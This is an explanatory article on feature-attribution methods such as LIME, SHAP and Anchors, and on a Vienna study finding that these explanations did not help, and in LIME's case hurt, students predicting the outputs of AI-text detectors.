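# Feature explanations of classifiers: useful for inspecting models and datasets, unsafe to show to untrained users

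## What feature explanations are and the two uses made of them

Feature explanations mark the words, pixels or table columns that drove a classifier's decision. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), Schoenegger, Xia and Roth of the University of Vienna see value in them for people who inspect models and datasets, but advise against building them in their current form into systems for untrained users. Their advice concerns software that detects AI-written text, but whether to show untrained users these explanations is also a question for classifiers that sort scans, loan applications or card payments.

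A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as marking a review as positive or negative, or a scan as healthy or diseased. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and nobody can tell from those values why the model made a particular decision. Engineers call such a model a black box. Some models, such as a short list of rules, are small enough to read. For the others, researchers have built methods that run after training and produce an explanation of a decision, called a post-hoc explanation. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the decision. Most post-hoc explanations are local, meaning that they cover a single decision rather than the model's general behaviour.

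### How the main methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to a classifier's internals, only the ability to feed it inputs and record the scores. To explain a decision on a text, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a linear model g, which predicts a copy's score by adding a constant and a fixed weight for each word still present. LIME chooses the g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f(z) is the classifier's score for a copy and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original, so closer copies count for more. The explanation is the list of words in g with their weights, and LIME caps the number of words to keep it short.

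For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words as it does for text. This limits what it can express, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no selection of patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME also generates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same document can produce different explanations.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The calculation starts from the model's average output when no features are known, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and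 averages each feature's changes. Equivalently, the value for feature i is the sum, over every set S of the other features, of the change f(S with i) − f(S) multiplied by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, where n is the number of features.

This rule is attractive because Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive scoring that meets three conditions: the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But exact scores can take too much computation. A text of 100 words has more than 10³⁰ subsets of words, so working versions of SHAP approximate the scores.

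Two years after introducing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced its scores with if-then rules in *Anchors*. Each rule nearly guarantees the model's decision however the rest of the input changes. For example, if a review contains "not" and "bad", the model predicts "positive". A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying it that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the few candidates with the highest precision, as estimated from sampled altered inputs. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a set precision (95% in the original work).

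Such a rule leaves out most of the input. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) contrasts Anchors, which extracts a minimal set of words sufficient for the prediction, with LIME and SHAP, which weight every word. In one of its examples, four words of a restaurant review form a rule with precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12. Close predictions produce long rules that apply to few other cases. An income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor for that prediction needed nine of his twelve recorded attributes and would apply to hardly anyone else.

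The same delete-and-rerun procedure can produce heat maps for images, but Grad-CAM computes them from values inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, image classifiers that pass a picture through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where it responded. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the maps from the last such layer. For a chosen class, say "cat", the method computes how much the class score would rise if each cell of each map rose slightly. It averages those figures into one weight per map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative totals to zero. On two standard networks the result is a 14-by-14 grid, which software then stretches over the photograph as a coloured overlay. At that resolution the map can locate a cat without showing why the network classified it as a "tiger cat" in particular,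 as Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge.

### One detector, several kinds of importance

Suppose a detector scores documents from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that a machine wrote them, and only two words in a certain document affect the score. The score is 0.50 with neither word, 0.70 with only "delve", 0.60 with only "moreover", and 0.95 with both, as in the original document. How important is each word?

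The words "delve" and "moreover" can be added in either order. Adding "delve" first raises the score from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 0.20, and adding it second raises the score from 0.60 to 0.95, a gain of 0.35. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.275. For "moreover" the gains are 0.10 and 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0.175. The two values sum to 0.45, the total increase in the score from 0.50 to 0.95.

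Deleting one word at a time from the finished document gives different figures. Deleting "delve" lowers the score by 0.35, and deleting "moreover" lowers it by 0.25. These drops sum to 0.60, although the two words together raised the score by only 0.45. Alone, "delve" adds 0.20 and "moreover" adds 0.10, so the other 0.15 of the rise is an interaction that appears only when both are present. Deletion counts that 0.15 in full for each word, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

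A LIME-style fit gives a different pair of scores, which depends on how quickly a copy's weight drops as words are deleted. If each deleted word halves the weight, the best-fitting formula gives "delve" 0.30 and "moreover" 0.20, and it puts the full document at 0.933 instead of 0.95. Lundberg and Lee proved that one weighting makes this kind of fit a Shapley calculation. That weighting places unlimited weight on the full document and the empty one, and here it gives the Shapley values, 0.275 and 0.175.

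| Definition of importance | "delve" | "moreover" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the word goes from the full document | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Rise when the word enters a document with neither | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| Weighted linear fit, weight halved per deletion | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

An anchor for this document would depend on the detector's threshold. If the detector labels text "machine" when the score is above 0.65, "delve" is enough for that label by itself, and "moreover" is not part of the explanation. If the threshold is 0.55, either word is enough, so there are two valid rules.

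In this example, every scoring method ranks "delve" highest, but the methods can disagree more than they do here. If either word alone raised the classifier's score to 0.95 and the second added nothing, each word would have a Shapley value of 0.225 but a deletion score of zero, because the score would stay at 0.95 when one word was removed. Someone reading the deletion scores would conclude that neither word mattered.

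All of this variation comes from a single design decision, how to reduce the scores to one number per word. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods by that decision and two others. One is how to remove a feature, since a blank, a neutral filler and a plausible substitute can each produce a different score for the document "without delve". The other is which behaviour of the model to track. A method can track the detector's score or its error, and on a human essay that the detector wrongly flags, a word that raises the score also raises the error. The numbers in the table are all correct, but they measure different things about the same four scores, and a person who sees a bar labelled "importance" cannot tell which of these it shows.

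### Inspecting a model and acting on a decision

Ribeiro and colleagues intended feature explanations for two uses from the start. The first is deciding whether to trust a single prediction. For example, a doctor reads that a patient's sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it, then decides whether to trust the prediction. The second is deciding whether to trust the model at all, which a practitioner does by reading a selection of explanations. To make that selection, they wrote a procedure that picks cases whose explanations cover as many influential features as possible without repeating one another.

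In inspection, people who build or audit a model use explanations to find faults in the model or its data. An inspector of the detector above might look through a few hundred explanations, notice "delve" near the top of most of them, and suspect that the detector reacts to the word no matter who wrote it. The inspector can easily test this by inserting the word into a hundred essays written by people and counting how many the detector now flags. If it flags many more than before, it has a fault, and perhaps a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the task, like the watermarks auditors have found in image collections. An explanation method that is wrong fairly often can still be useful for inspection, because the experiment catches its errors and a false lead wastes only a few hours.

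A user-facing explanation is shown to someone who acts on a decision or is affected by it. For example, a teacher might see that an AI-text detector has flagged a student's essay and highlighted the word "delve" in red. The teacher usually cannot rerun the detector on altered versions of the essay, does not have a hundred other cases to compare it with, and must either accuse the student or let the matter go. An untrained teacher also has not been taught how the software produces the explanation or how it can mislead, and so has nothing to correct a wrong explanation with.

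When a heat map highlights an odd region in a photograph of a bird, the model may have relied on the wrong thing, or the heat map may be wrong about a sound model. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out that people cannot tell these cases apart by eye, and that a sensible-looking map does not prove the model is sensible. Someone inspecting the model can paint over the region and run the model again, but a user can only look at the map. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people trusted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

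Untrained people can use explanations to inspect a model, and professionals can use them to decide individual cases. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited online workers with no background in machine learning, showed them explanations from a flawed text classifier and asked which words it should ignore. After the researchers removed those words and retrained it, the classifier worked better on new web pages. The workers were inspecting the model, and retraining it tested their judgement. Selvaraju and colleagues also reported that their heat maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Fraud analysts, by contrast, are professionals who read explanations all day but still have to decide each case as it comes. Whether an explanation is safe to show therefore depends less on the reader's job title than on whether the reader can check the explanation before acting.

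### What the studies measure

Researchers have tested explanations with measures that sound similar but differ, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Two of these measures can be used without human participants.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. This is hard to measure for a black box because nobody knows what the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review, so they knew which words LIME should find. It recovered more than 90% of them. This result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well LIME explains a large neural network. For larger models, researchers often delete the highest-scoring words and check whether the model's answer changes sooner than it does when they delete words at random. As the worked example shows, this test favours methods that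 define importance by deletion. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that it may be at odds with Shapley values, which average over many combinations of words. Deleting words also produces text unlike what a detector normally processes.

An explanation is stable if it changes little between runs, or between inputs the model treats alike. An explanation that changes when the method is rerun on the same input can hardly support a decision, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. For example, a method that always highlighted the first word of a document would be perfectly stable, even if the model ignored that word.

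The usual test of whether people learn anything from explanations is forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output on new inputs, including its mistakes, with and without having seen explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a careful version with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each participant studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the new cases again. The researchers kept the explained examples separate from the test cases because a LIME explanation shows the model's probability, which gives the answer away. They also included as many wrong model predictions as right ones, so that participants could not score well by giving the correct answers instead of predicting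 the model's. In their study, which also included a test on edited inputs, LIME raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tables of personal data, but no method produced a clear gain on film reviews.

Other studies use the same name for an easier test. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants estimate the model's prediction for a case and may see the explanation of that case while they do so. This tests whether people can read the explanation, but not whether they can apply what they learned from it to a new case. A related test, counterfactual simulation, uses altered inputs. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies to large language models, the predictor sees the original input, output and explanation and must work out what the model will do after an edit to the input. In *Rules or Weights?*, participants edit the input themselves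 to try to change the model's prediction.

Results also depend on how a test scores unanswered questions. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on 26 students with some machine-learning coursework, they let them answer "I don't know". On the income data, after one explanation, students with an anchor answered only 43% of cases but got all of those right. Those with a LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong prediction is worse than none, but the LIME group made more correct predictions over all cases, roughly 61 in 100 against 43. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question, partly to keep explanations that cover few cases from gaining this advantage.

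Forward simulation measures understanding, which matters to someone making a decision only if it helps them decide well. The accuracy of person plus model is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the model's help. Overreliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. Both can rise together. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a reviewer without explanations accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The reviewer then makes 72 correct decisions, 60 by accepting right answers and 12 by overruling wrong ones. If explanations make the reviewer more trusting whether the model is right or wrong, they might accept 72 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Correct decisions would rise to 78, but overreliance would rise from 40% of the model's errors to 70%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an error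 does, and a false accusation of cheating does much more harm than a bad film recommendation.

Perceived usefulness is how helpful people say an explanation is. It is easy to collect, but Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the text task, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 5.2. A modest link is therefore possible, but the result doesn't justify using ratings as a substitute for measuring performance.

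### The right comparison

In a working system, people almost always see an explanation together with the model's answer, and the answer may help a good deal by itself. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly unaided, 80% when they see a model's answer, and 80% when they see the answer with a heat map. A study that compared only the first and last of these groups would credit the heat map with a ten-point gain that came from the model's answer. A prediction-only baseline, in which people see the model's answer without an explanation, prevents this error. It also matches the choice a developer faces, since the system will usually include the model either way and the developer must decide whether to show an explanation too.

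In forward simulation, the equivalent baseline is the same examples and model outputs without explanations. Hase and Bansal say no earlier simulation study had included it. They attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone, which is a little too confident, because their participants were also studying the examples for a second time. Schoenegger and colleagues, who adapted the design, acknowledge that it cannot fully separate the effect of explanations from growing familiarity with the material. A parallel group that reviewed the examples without explanations would separate the two effects.

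Even a comparison with a prediction-only group doesn't rule out that people may respond to the mere presence of a chart. To control for this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo. They asked 796 online workers to pick the more accurate of two models of Airbnb prices, and showed some of them bar charts of random numbers instead of real attributions. Overall, the placebo group chose correctly 54.8% of the time and the SHAP group 61.6%. On a version of the data with eight extra columns, the figures were 60.2% and 69.5%. The researchers suspect that workers with no other useful information picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which is the correct choice in six cases out of ten on that version. SHAP's lead over the placebo there is about nine points, less than half its lead over random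 guessing.

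## The Vienna study of explained text detectors

Earlier user studies had mostly tested feature explanations on tasks that people do well, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Spotting machine-written text is harder, because few readers know how ChatGPT's prose differs from a person's. A detector may also rely on differences that no reader would notice. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth tested the explanation methods LIME, SHAP and Anchors on three detectors, using five automated tests and a user study. They published the paper in 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Schoenegger's 2024 master's thesis, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, describes the same experiments in more detail.

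### Texts, detectors and a limited budget

The texts are answers to questions about subjects such as finance, medicine and computer science, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They come from a dataset that Guo and colleagues released in 2023. The Vienna team removed two parts of the dataset because leftovers from web crawling, such as stray spaces and oddly formatted links, revealed which answers people had written. A detector could have used these leftovers to score well without learning anything about writing. Of the 1,016 remaining texts, each 50 to 150 words long, the team used 305 (153 by people and 152 by ChatGPT) because a single explanation can take minutes to compute.

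Two of the detectors build on RoBERTa, a language model that developers can retrain to sort texts into categories. Guo and colleagues trained one on ChatGPT answers, and it labelled 99% of the 305 texts correctly. Solaiman and colleagues trained the other in 2019 on the output of GPT-2, a much older model, and it still labelled 92% correctly.

DetectGPT needs no training on examples. It makes slightly rewritten versions z of a text x and computes log p(x) minus the average of log p(z), where p is the probability that a language model gives to a text. Rewriting usually lowers p more for a machine-written text than for a human one, so a large difference is evidence that a machine wrote x. The Vienna team ran DetectGPT with a small language model and five rewrites per text instead of the usual 100, and it labelled 74% of the texts correctly. It mislabelled 75 of the 152 ChatGPT texts as human,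 but only 3 of the 153 human texts as machine-written.

None of the three detectors is recent, and results from one may not carry over to another. Stowe and Patil evaluated 15 detection models in *Spotlights and Blindspots* and found that no single system did best everywhere.

The team also adjusted the explanation methods to limit computing time. It used 1,000 altered copies of each text for LIME instead of the default 5,000, and only 500 for DetectGPT, so that LIME would take about as long as SHAP. The version of SHAP it used scores groups of words together, which makes it practical to approximate the Shapley values. Anchors were the hardest to compute. With default settings, the search often ran for over an hour on one document without finishing, so the team lowered the required precision to 75%, capped the number of samples and changed at most a fifth of the words in each altered copy.

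Schoenegger concedes that these limits arguably made LIME's and Anchors' explanations worse. How much that matters depends on the use. In the Vienna study, explaining a RoBERTa detector's decision took about 30 seconds with LIME or SHAP and five minutes with Anchors. Software that explains each decision while a teacher waits would have to be faster, but someone inspecting a model or dataset can leave a computer running overnight and might get better explanations from the same methods.

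### Tests of faithfulness

For the pointing game, the team combined human and ChatGPT sentences from different texts into hybrid documents and ran a detector on each document. If the detector labels a hybrid "machine", the ChatGPT sentences presumably caused that label, so the top-scoring word in a faithful explanation should come from one of them. Each hybrid where it does counts as a hit. The words in an anchor aren't ranked, so an anchor counts as a fraction of a hit, equal to the share of its words that come from the right sentences.

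SHAP scored 0.692, Anchors 0.589 and LIME 0.546, while random word scores got 0.565. LIME did no better than chance, since the small difference between its score and the random one is not statistically significant. SHAP clearly did better than chance, but its top word came from a sentence of the wrong class in about three in ten hybrids.

The pointing game assumes that a detector's answer comes from the sentences that match it, which is doubtful for the GPT-2-trained detector. A randomly chosen word's hit rate is about equal to the share of the hybrid's words that belong to the class the detector chose. For the ChatGPT-trained detector this rate was 0.635, so its answers tended to follow the larger part of the text. For the GPT-2-trained detector it was 0.484, so its answers on hybrids had little to do with which class supplied more words. LIME scored 0.402 on the GPT-2-trained detector,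 significantly worse than chance. The test cannot show whether LIME pointed to the wrong words or the detector was reacting to sentences that didn't match its answer and LIME correctly identified them.

The token-removal test, which needs no hybrids, masks the highest-scoring words in texts that a detector classified correctly and measures how far accuracy falls. Accuracy on these texts starts at 100%, so the fall equals the share of decisions that changed. Masking ten words chosen by SHAP changed 50.4% of the decisions, compared with 46.9% for LIME and 28.3% for Anchors. Masking ten random words changed 51.2%.

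By this measure, no method was better than random selection at finding the words that mattered. According to Schoenegger's abstract, SHAP beat the random baseline in both tests of faithfulness, but the scores at ten words don't support that. Before that point, LIME's curve falls slightly faster than SHAP's, so SHAP isn't ahead there either. Only the pointing game therefore supports ranking SHAP as the most faithful of the three methods.

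The masking itself may have spoiled the test, since ten gaps badly damage such a short text. About half of the texts belong to each class, so if a detector put almost every damaged text in the same class, about half of its correct decisions would become wrong whichever words were masked. The test is also a poor fit for Anchors, which doesn't search for the words whose removal would change the most decisions.

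The team repeated the test on the 105 decisions that the detectors had got wrong, where masking influential words should correct the answer. Masking the words in anchors corrected all of them, compared with 75.1% for random masking, 62.3% for SHAP and 57.3% for LIME. However, 78 of the 105 errors came from DetectGPT and only three from the ChatGPT-trained detector. Schoenegger thinks there are too few errors to learn more from them.

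### Tests of stability

The team measured consistency by explaining the same document five times with different random seeds and comparing the scores using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. LIME scored 0.136 and Anchors 0.160, far too low to rely on. A teacher who pressed "explain" twice could see two largely different lists of words for the same essay. SHAP averaged 0.695 across the three detectors. It scored exactly 1 on the two RoBERTa detectors, because this version of SHAP involves no randomness. It scored only 0.084 on DetectGPT, which makes its rewrites at random, so both its output and SHAP's explanation change from run to run.

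Continuity is agreement between explanations of nearly identical documents. The team replaced one word in each document with text from a language model, kept only changes that left the detector's answer the same, and compared the explanations. Agreement averaged 0.596 for SHAP, 0.394 for LIME and 0.210 for Anchors. Oddly, LIME's explanations agreed more when the documents had been altered than when they were identical. Schoenegger attributes this partly to the software, which reset LIME's random number generator before every explanation in this test, so LIME deleted much the same words each time. The 0.394 therefore probably overstates LIME's continuity.

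Contrastivity is the opposite requirement, that explanations should differ when the answer does. The team deleted the end of a document and had a language model write a new ending, deleting more each time until the detector changed its answer. They discarded pairs of original and altered documents in which more than half of the text had changed. Since the beginning stayed the same, the new ending must have caused the change in answer. The first check is whether the explanation gives the new ending more weight towards the new answer than it gave the old ending. The second is whether it gives the new ending more weight than the unchanged beginning. SHAP passed the first check in 79.9% of pairs and the second in 77.4%, while LIME passed each in just under 60%. Anchors passed the second check in only 28.9% of pairs, well below chance.

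| Test | Random | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, hits | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.692 |
| Correct decisions changed, ten words masked | 51.2% | 46.9% | 28.3% | 50.4% |
| Wrong decisions corrected, ten words masked | 75.1% | 57.3% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Consistency, alpha | −0.167 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 0.695 |
| Continuity, alpha | −0.139 | 0.394 | 0.210 | 0.596 |
| New ending outweighs old ending | 0.486 | 0.598 | 0.512 | 0.799 |
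| New ending outweighs shared beginning | 0.498 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.774 |

SHAP is the best of the three overall, and Schoenegger and colleagues recommend it for inspection based on these tests. The evidence for SHAP comes mainly from the two RoBERTa detectors, so the recommendation is less general than the averages suggest. On DetectGPT, SHAP was barely consistent, had a lower continuity score than LIME (0.081 against 0.265) and scored about the same in the pointing game (0.635 against 0.631).

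### The user study

The team recruited 36 bachelor's, master's and doctoral students with a background in computer science and a good command of English, and paid each €10. Twenty-seven of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each student saw one method applied to one detector, with four students for each of the nine combinations, or twelve per method.

The study used a version of Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, with four phases. Students first looked at 18 documents with the detector's answers and tried to name a reason for each answer. They then predicted the detector's answers on 18 new documents, with instructions to give the answer they expected from the detector even if they thought it was wrong. Next, they returned to the first 18 documents, now with explanations and a page on how to read them, and rated each explanation. Finally, they predicted the detector's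 answers on the second 18 again. The measure of usefulness is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions.

A student can apply an explanation to a new document only if the two have something in common. The team therefore matched each document in the first set with one in the second whose explanation was similar, rather than choosing documents at random. The team used each method to choose six of the 18 pairs, so a student who saw LIME explanations worked with six pairs matched on LIME and twelve matched on the other methods. The matching was also loose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the LIME and SHAP explanations in a pair had an average similarity between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the detector, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for random pairs.

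Two pairs of texts from the thesis illustrate how little there was to learn from the explanations. In one pair, both texts are about trading stock options, and DetectGPT labelled both "human". LIME's list for the first text includes "options", "risk", "contract", "that", "to" and "for", with weights of around 0.05. The only content word that also appears in its list for the second text is "options", which is the topic of both and hardly a sign of human writing. In the other pair, one text warns against replacing medical treatment with homeopathy and the other against evading taxes. The anchor they share is the single word "and". The rule "a text containing 'and' is machine-written" is useless for predicting the detector's output, since almost every English text contains the word. "And" qualified as an anchor because the detector still labelled most lightly edited copies "machine", and almost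 any word can qualify when a decision is that robust.

The table gives the results as numbers of correct predictions. Twelve students made 18 predictions each, so every method has 216 predictions per round.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 160 | 139 | 0.741 to 0.644 | 0.006 |
| Anchors | 150 | 151 | 0.694 to 0.699 | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 163 | 168 | 0.755 to 0.778 | 0.551 |

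Students who saw LIME explanations got worse at predicting the detector's output. The paper reports a change of −13.12%, which is the relative fall in correct predictions, from 160 to 139. The fall is 9.7 percentage points, or slightly less than two predictions per student. The changes for Anchors and SHAP are small enough to be due to chance.

The students' ratings of the explanations ran opposite to their accuracy. They rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5: that they understood why the detector made its decision, that they now better understood how it worked, and that the explanation would help them predict its decisions. LIME averaged 3.60, 3.37 and 3.31 on these, SHAP 3.06, 2.86 and 2.84, and Anchors 2.57, 2.48 and 2.51. The four students who saw LIME explanations of the GPT-2-trained detector gave the highest ratings of any group, averaging 4.00 on the first statement,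 yet their accuracy fell by the largest proportion, from 49 correct predictions out of 72 to 41.

The ratings may partly reflect the display. LIME showed ten words in a familiar bar chart, while SHAP scored every word in the document and displayed the scores in a less familiar plot of opposing forces. Schoenegger names both the shorter list and the familiar chart as possible reasons for LIME's popularity. The display also complicates the accuracy results. The study compared three complete packages of algorithm and display, and nobody saw SHAP's scores cut down to ten words in a bar chart, so we can't determine which part of the LIME package lowered accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues add that students may have rated how much they had learned about ChatGPT's style rather than about the detector.

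### How firm the LIME result is

The p-value for LIME comes from McNemar's test, which counts only the predictions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If LIME had no effect, the two kinds of change would be equally likely. The p-values the team reports for the three detectors are consistent with 38 changes for the worse and 17 for the better. A split at least that uneven comes up in about six or seven of every thousand runs of 55 fair coin tosses.

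But a student's predictions, unlike coin tosses, are not independent of one another. Suppose a student concludes from LIME's lists that technical words mean "human" and applies this rule throughout the last phase. Several predictions then get worse together, and McNemar's test counts each as separate evidence. The size of this problem is unknown because it depends on how strongly each student's changes were correlated. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would raise the p-value from 0.006 to about 0.06. Hase and Bansal dealt with the problem by resampling whole participants and whole test items when they calculated their uncertainty.

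The results for the individual detectors aren't significant either. After seeing explanations, the LIME groups got eight fewer predictions right on the GPT-2-trained detector (p = 0.057), eight fewer on DetectGPT (p = 0.134) and five fewer on the ChatGPT-trained one (p = 0.359). With only four students in each group, chance matters a great deal. All the students assigned to the GPT-2-trained detector saw the same documents, yet before anyone had seen an explanation, the future LIME group got 49 predictions right and the future Anchors group 41. That gap of eight is as large as the drop after LIME's explanations. Luck can still affect the results even though each student is compared with their own earlier score, which removes differences in ability.

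The Vienna study also had no parallel group without explanations, so tiredness or practice could have affected the scores. This matters less for the LIME result, because tiredness alone would have lowered the scores of all three groups, and the SHAP and Anchors groups' scores held up after the same amount of work. The problem is more serious for SHAP and Anchors, because nobody knows what those groups would have scored without explanations. If practice alone would have added five points, then SHAP's explanations lowered the score, even though it rose by 2.3 points.

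SHAP's result is also imprecise. Even if all 216 predictions were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a worthwhile gain of about 8, and the true range is probably wider.

LIME's harm is still probably real. The losses appeared with all three detectors, and LIME had already done badly in the automated tests, where its pointing-game score was at chance level and its explanations changed from run to run. Schoenegger considers it plausible that studying 18 such explanations misled people, but says that finding the cause would take another user study.

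### The parent study and its one clear benefit

Hase and Bansal measured a gain of about 11 percentage points for LIME on tabular data, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 (p = 0.014). On film reviews, LIME made no measurable difference (0.99 points, with an interval from about −9 to 11). Participants gave LIME the highest average rating on both kinds of data. People in the Vienna study also liked it, although it seems to have done harm there.

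The evidence for a benefit on tables is weaker than its p-value suggests. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data. If none of the ten combinations had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.014. The gain on tables also combines results from forward simulation, the task in Vienna, and counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation alone, with tables and reviews combined, LIME's gain was 5.7 points and not significant (p = 0.197).

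Still, there is good reason to expect explanations to work better on tables. Every person in the income data has an age, an education and an occupation, so someone who learns that the model gives education a lot of weight can use this on the next case. Words recur less reliably. A list that names "contract" and "stocks" doesn't help with a text about homeopathy, and a detector may be reacting to word frequencies or sentence patterns that a list of words can't express. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their own results, since film reviews contain obvious words of praise and blame, while the signs of machine-written text are subtle and far more varied. Memory is another obstacle. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and the Vienna students had 18, most of them much longer than the single-sentence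 reviews.

The Vienna team also dropped a safeguard from the parent study, which had used equal numbers of right and wrong model answers. They balanced the documents only by the detector's answer, with as many labelled "machine" as "human". The ChatGPT-trained detector was wrong on just 3 of the 305 texts, so predicting its answer was almost the same task as recognising ChatGPT's writing. Students could do that well without knowing anything about the detector, which may be why the groups assigned to it already averaged about 75% before they saw any explanations. This could also account for some of the harm, because students who were doing well by judging the whole text might have switched to looking for LIME's words and done worse. The study didn't record how students made their choices, so this is only a guess.

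### What the advice covers

Schoenegger and colleagues "advise against implementing combinations of these methods and detectors in their current form" in systems for untrained users. Their advice covers only three explanation methods, run on a limited budget and paired with three particular detectors. It does not rule out showing people explanations with better displays or after training.

The evidence for this advice differs by method. The study measured a loss with LIME, and the high ratings suggest that users would not notice it. With SHAP and Anchors, the study only failed to measure a gain. Advising against these two on that basis assumes that explanations should be shown to users only after they have been found to help. That rule is reasonable when a wrong decision can get a student wrongly accused of cheating, but the experiment cannot establish it.

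The students also did a different task from the one a teacher would face. They had to predict the detector's answers, whereas a teacher sees the detector's answer and must decide whether a student wrote the essay. The study didn't measure whether explanations make that decision more accurate, or whether they increase overreliance by making a false alarm look well founded. The best argument for applying the result to teachers is that someone who understands a detector poorly will probably judge its alarms poorly too. A teacher with no technical background also seems unlikely to get more out of a list of weighted words than computer science students did. But a teacher knows the student's earlier work and can check an explanation against it, while the participants in Vienna had nothing comparable.

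Schoenegger and colleagues also recommend the methods, SHAP in particular, for exploratory inspection of models and datasets. The user study bears on this advice too, because the students looked through explained decisions to work out how the detector behaves, as an inspector would. The 2026 revision describes their task as an imitation of model inspection. If that description is right, the result counts against the recommended use, because students who inspected a detector with SHAP's help did not get measurably better at predicting its decisions.

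In the thesis, Schoenegger takes the opposite view and calls the set-up "not representative" of inspection, because the students knew nothing about how the detectors were built, saw few explanations and spent little time on them. Researchers who inspect a model know its design and can look at as many examples as they like. This is a fair point, and researchers can also test a suspicion by editing a text and running the detector again, which the students could not do. However, if the study does not represent inspection, the recommendation has no evidence from people to support it. The only remaining evidence is from the automated tests, where SHAP did well on two detectors out of three and failed to beat random masking.

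Schoenegger surveyed earlier work and found eight papers that applied explanation methods to text detectors, seven of them using SHAP. In most, researchers read highlighted texts and looked for patterns. They noticed, for instance, that ChatGPT describes restaurants in general terms while people recount a visit, and that it puts summaries of results where they don't belong. Such patterns are useful leads that anyone can check by counting. One of the eight papers instead ranked words by their average SHAP score across many documents. Schoenegger considers this averaging invalid, because each explanation holds only for its own document and the same word can mean different things in different texts.

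Nobody in the Vienna study tried to find such a pattern or a fault in a detector. To test the recommended use directly, researchers would have to give some inspectors SHAP explanations and others only the detector's answers, and count how many real faults each group found.

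## How explained text detectors have been built and checked since

Developers have kept building text detectors with explanations for teachers, journalists and customer-service staff. To meet the objections raised in Vienna, a new system would need explanations that reliably reflect what the detector used, and evidence that people judge its answers better with the explanations than without them. LIME's high ratings in Vienna showed that popularity is not enough.

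### Scores rewritten as sentences

Some developers kept the attribution scores and translated them into plain language. Yuan, Li and colleagues built a detector for chatbots that pose as customers in online service chats, described in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025). They cite the Vienna study as an example of explaining decisions with feature weights, which service staff without technical training cannot use. EMMM calculates a variant of Shapley values and inserts the top-scoring words and actions, such as stating the number of travellers, into template sentences. It produces an explanation in less than a second, so speed is no longer an obstacle.

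Thirteen people each compared EMMM's reports with plain lists of scores for four samples, and preferred the reports in 36 of 52 answers (69%). Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reports significantly improve comprehension, but the study measured only preference.

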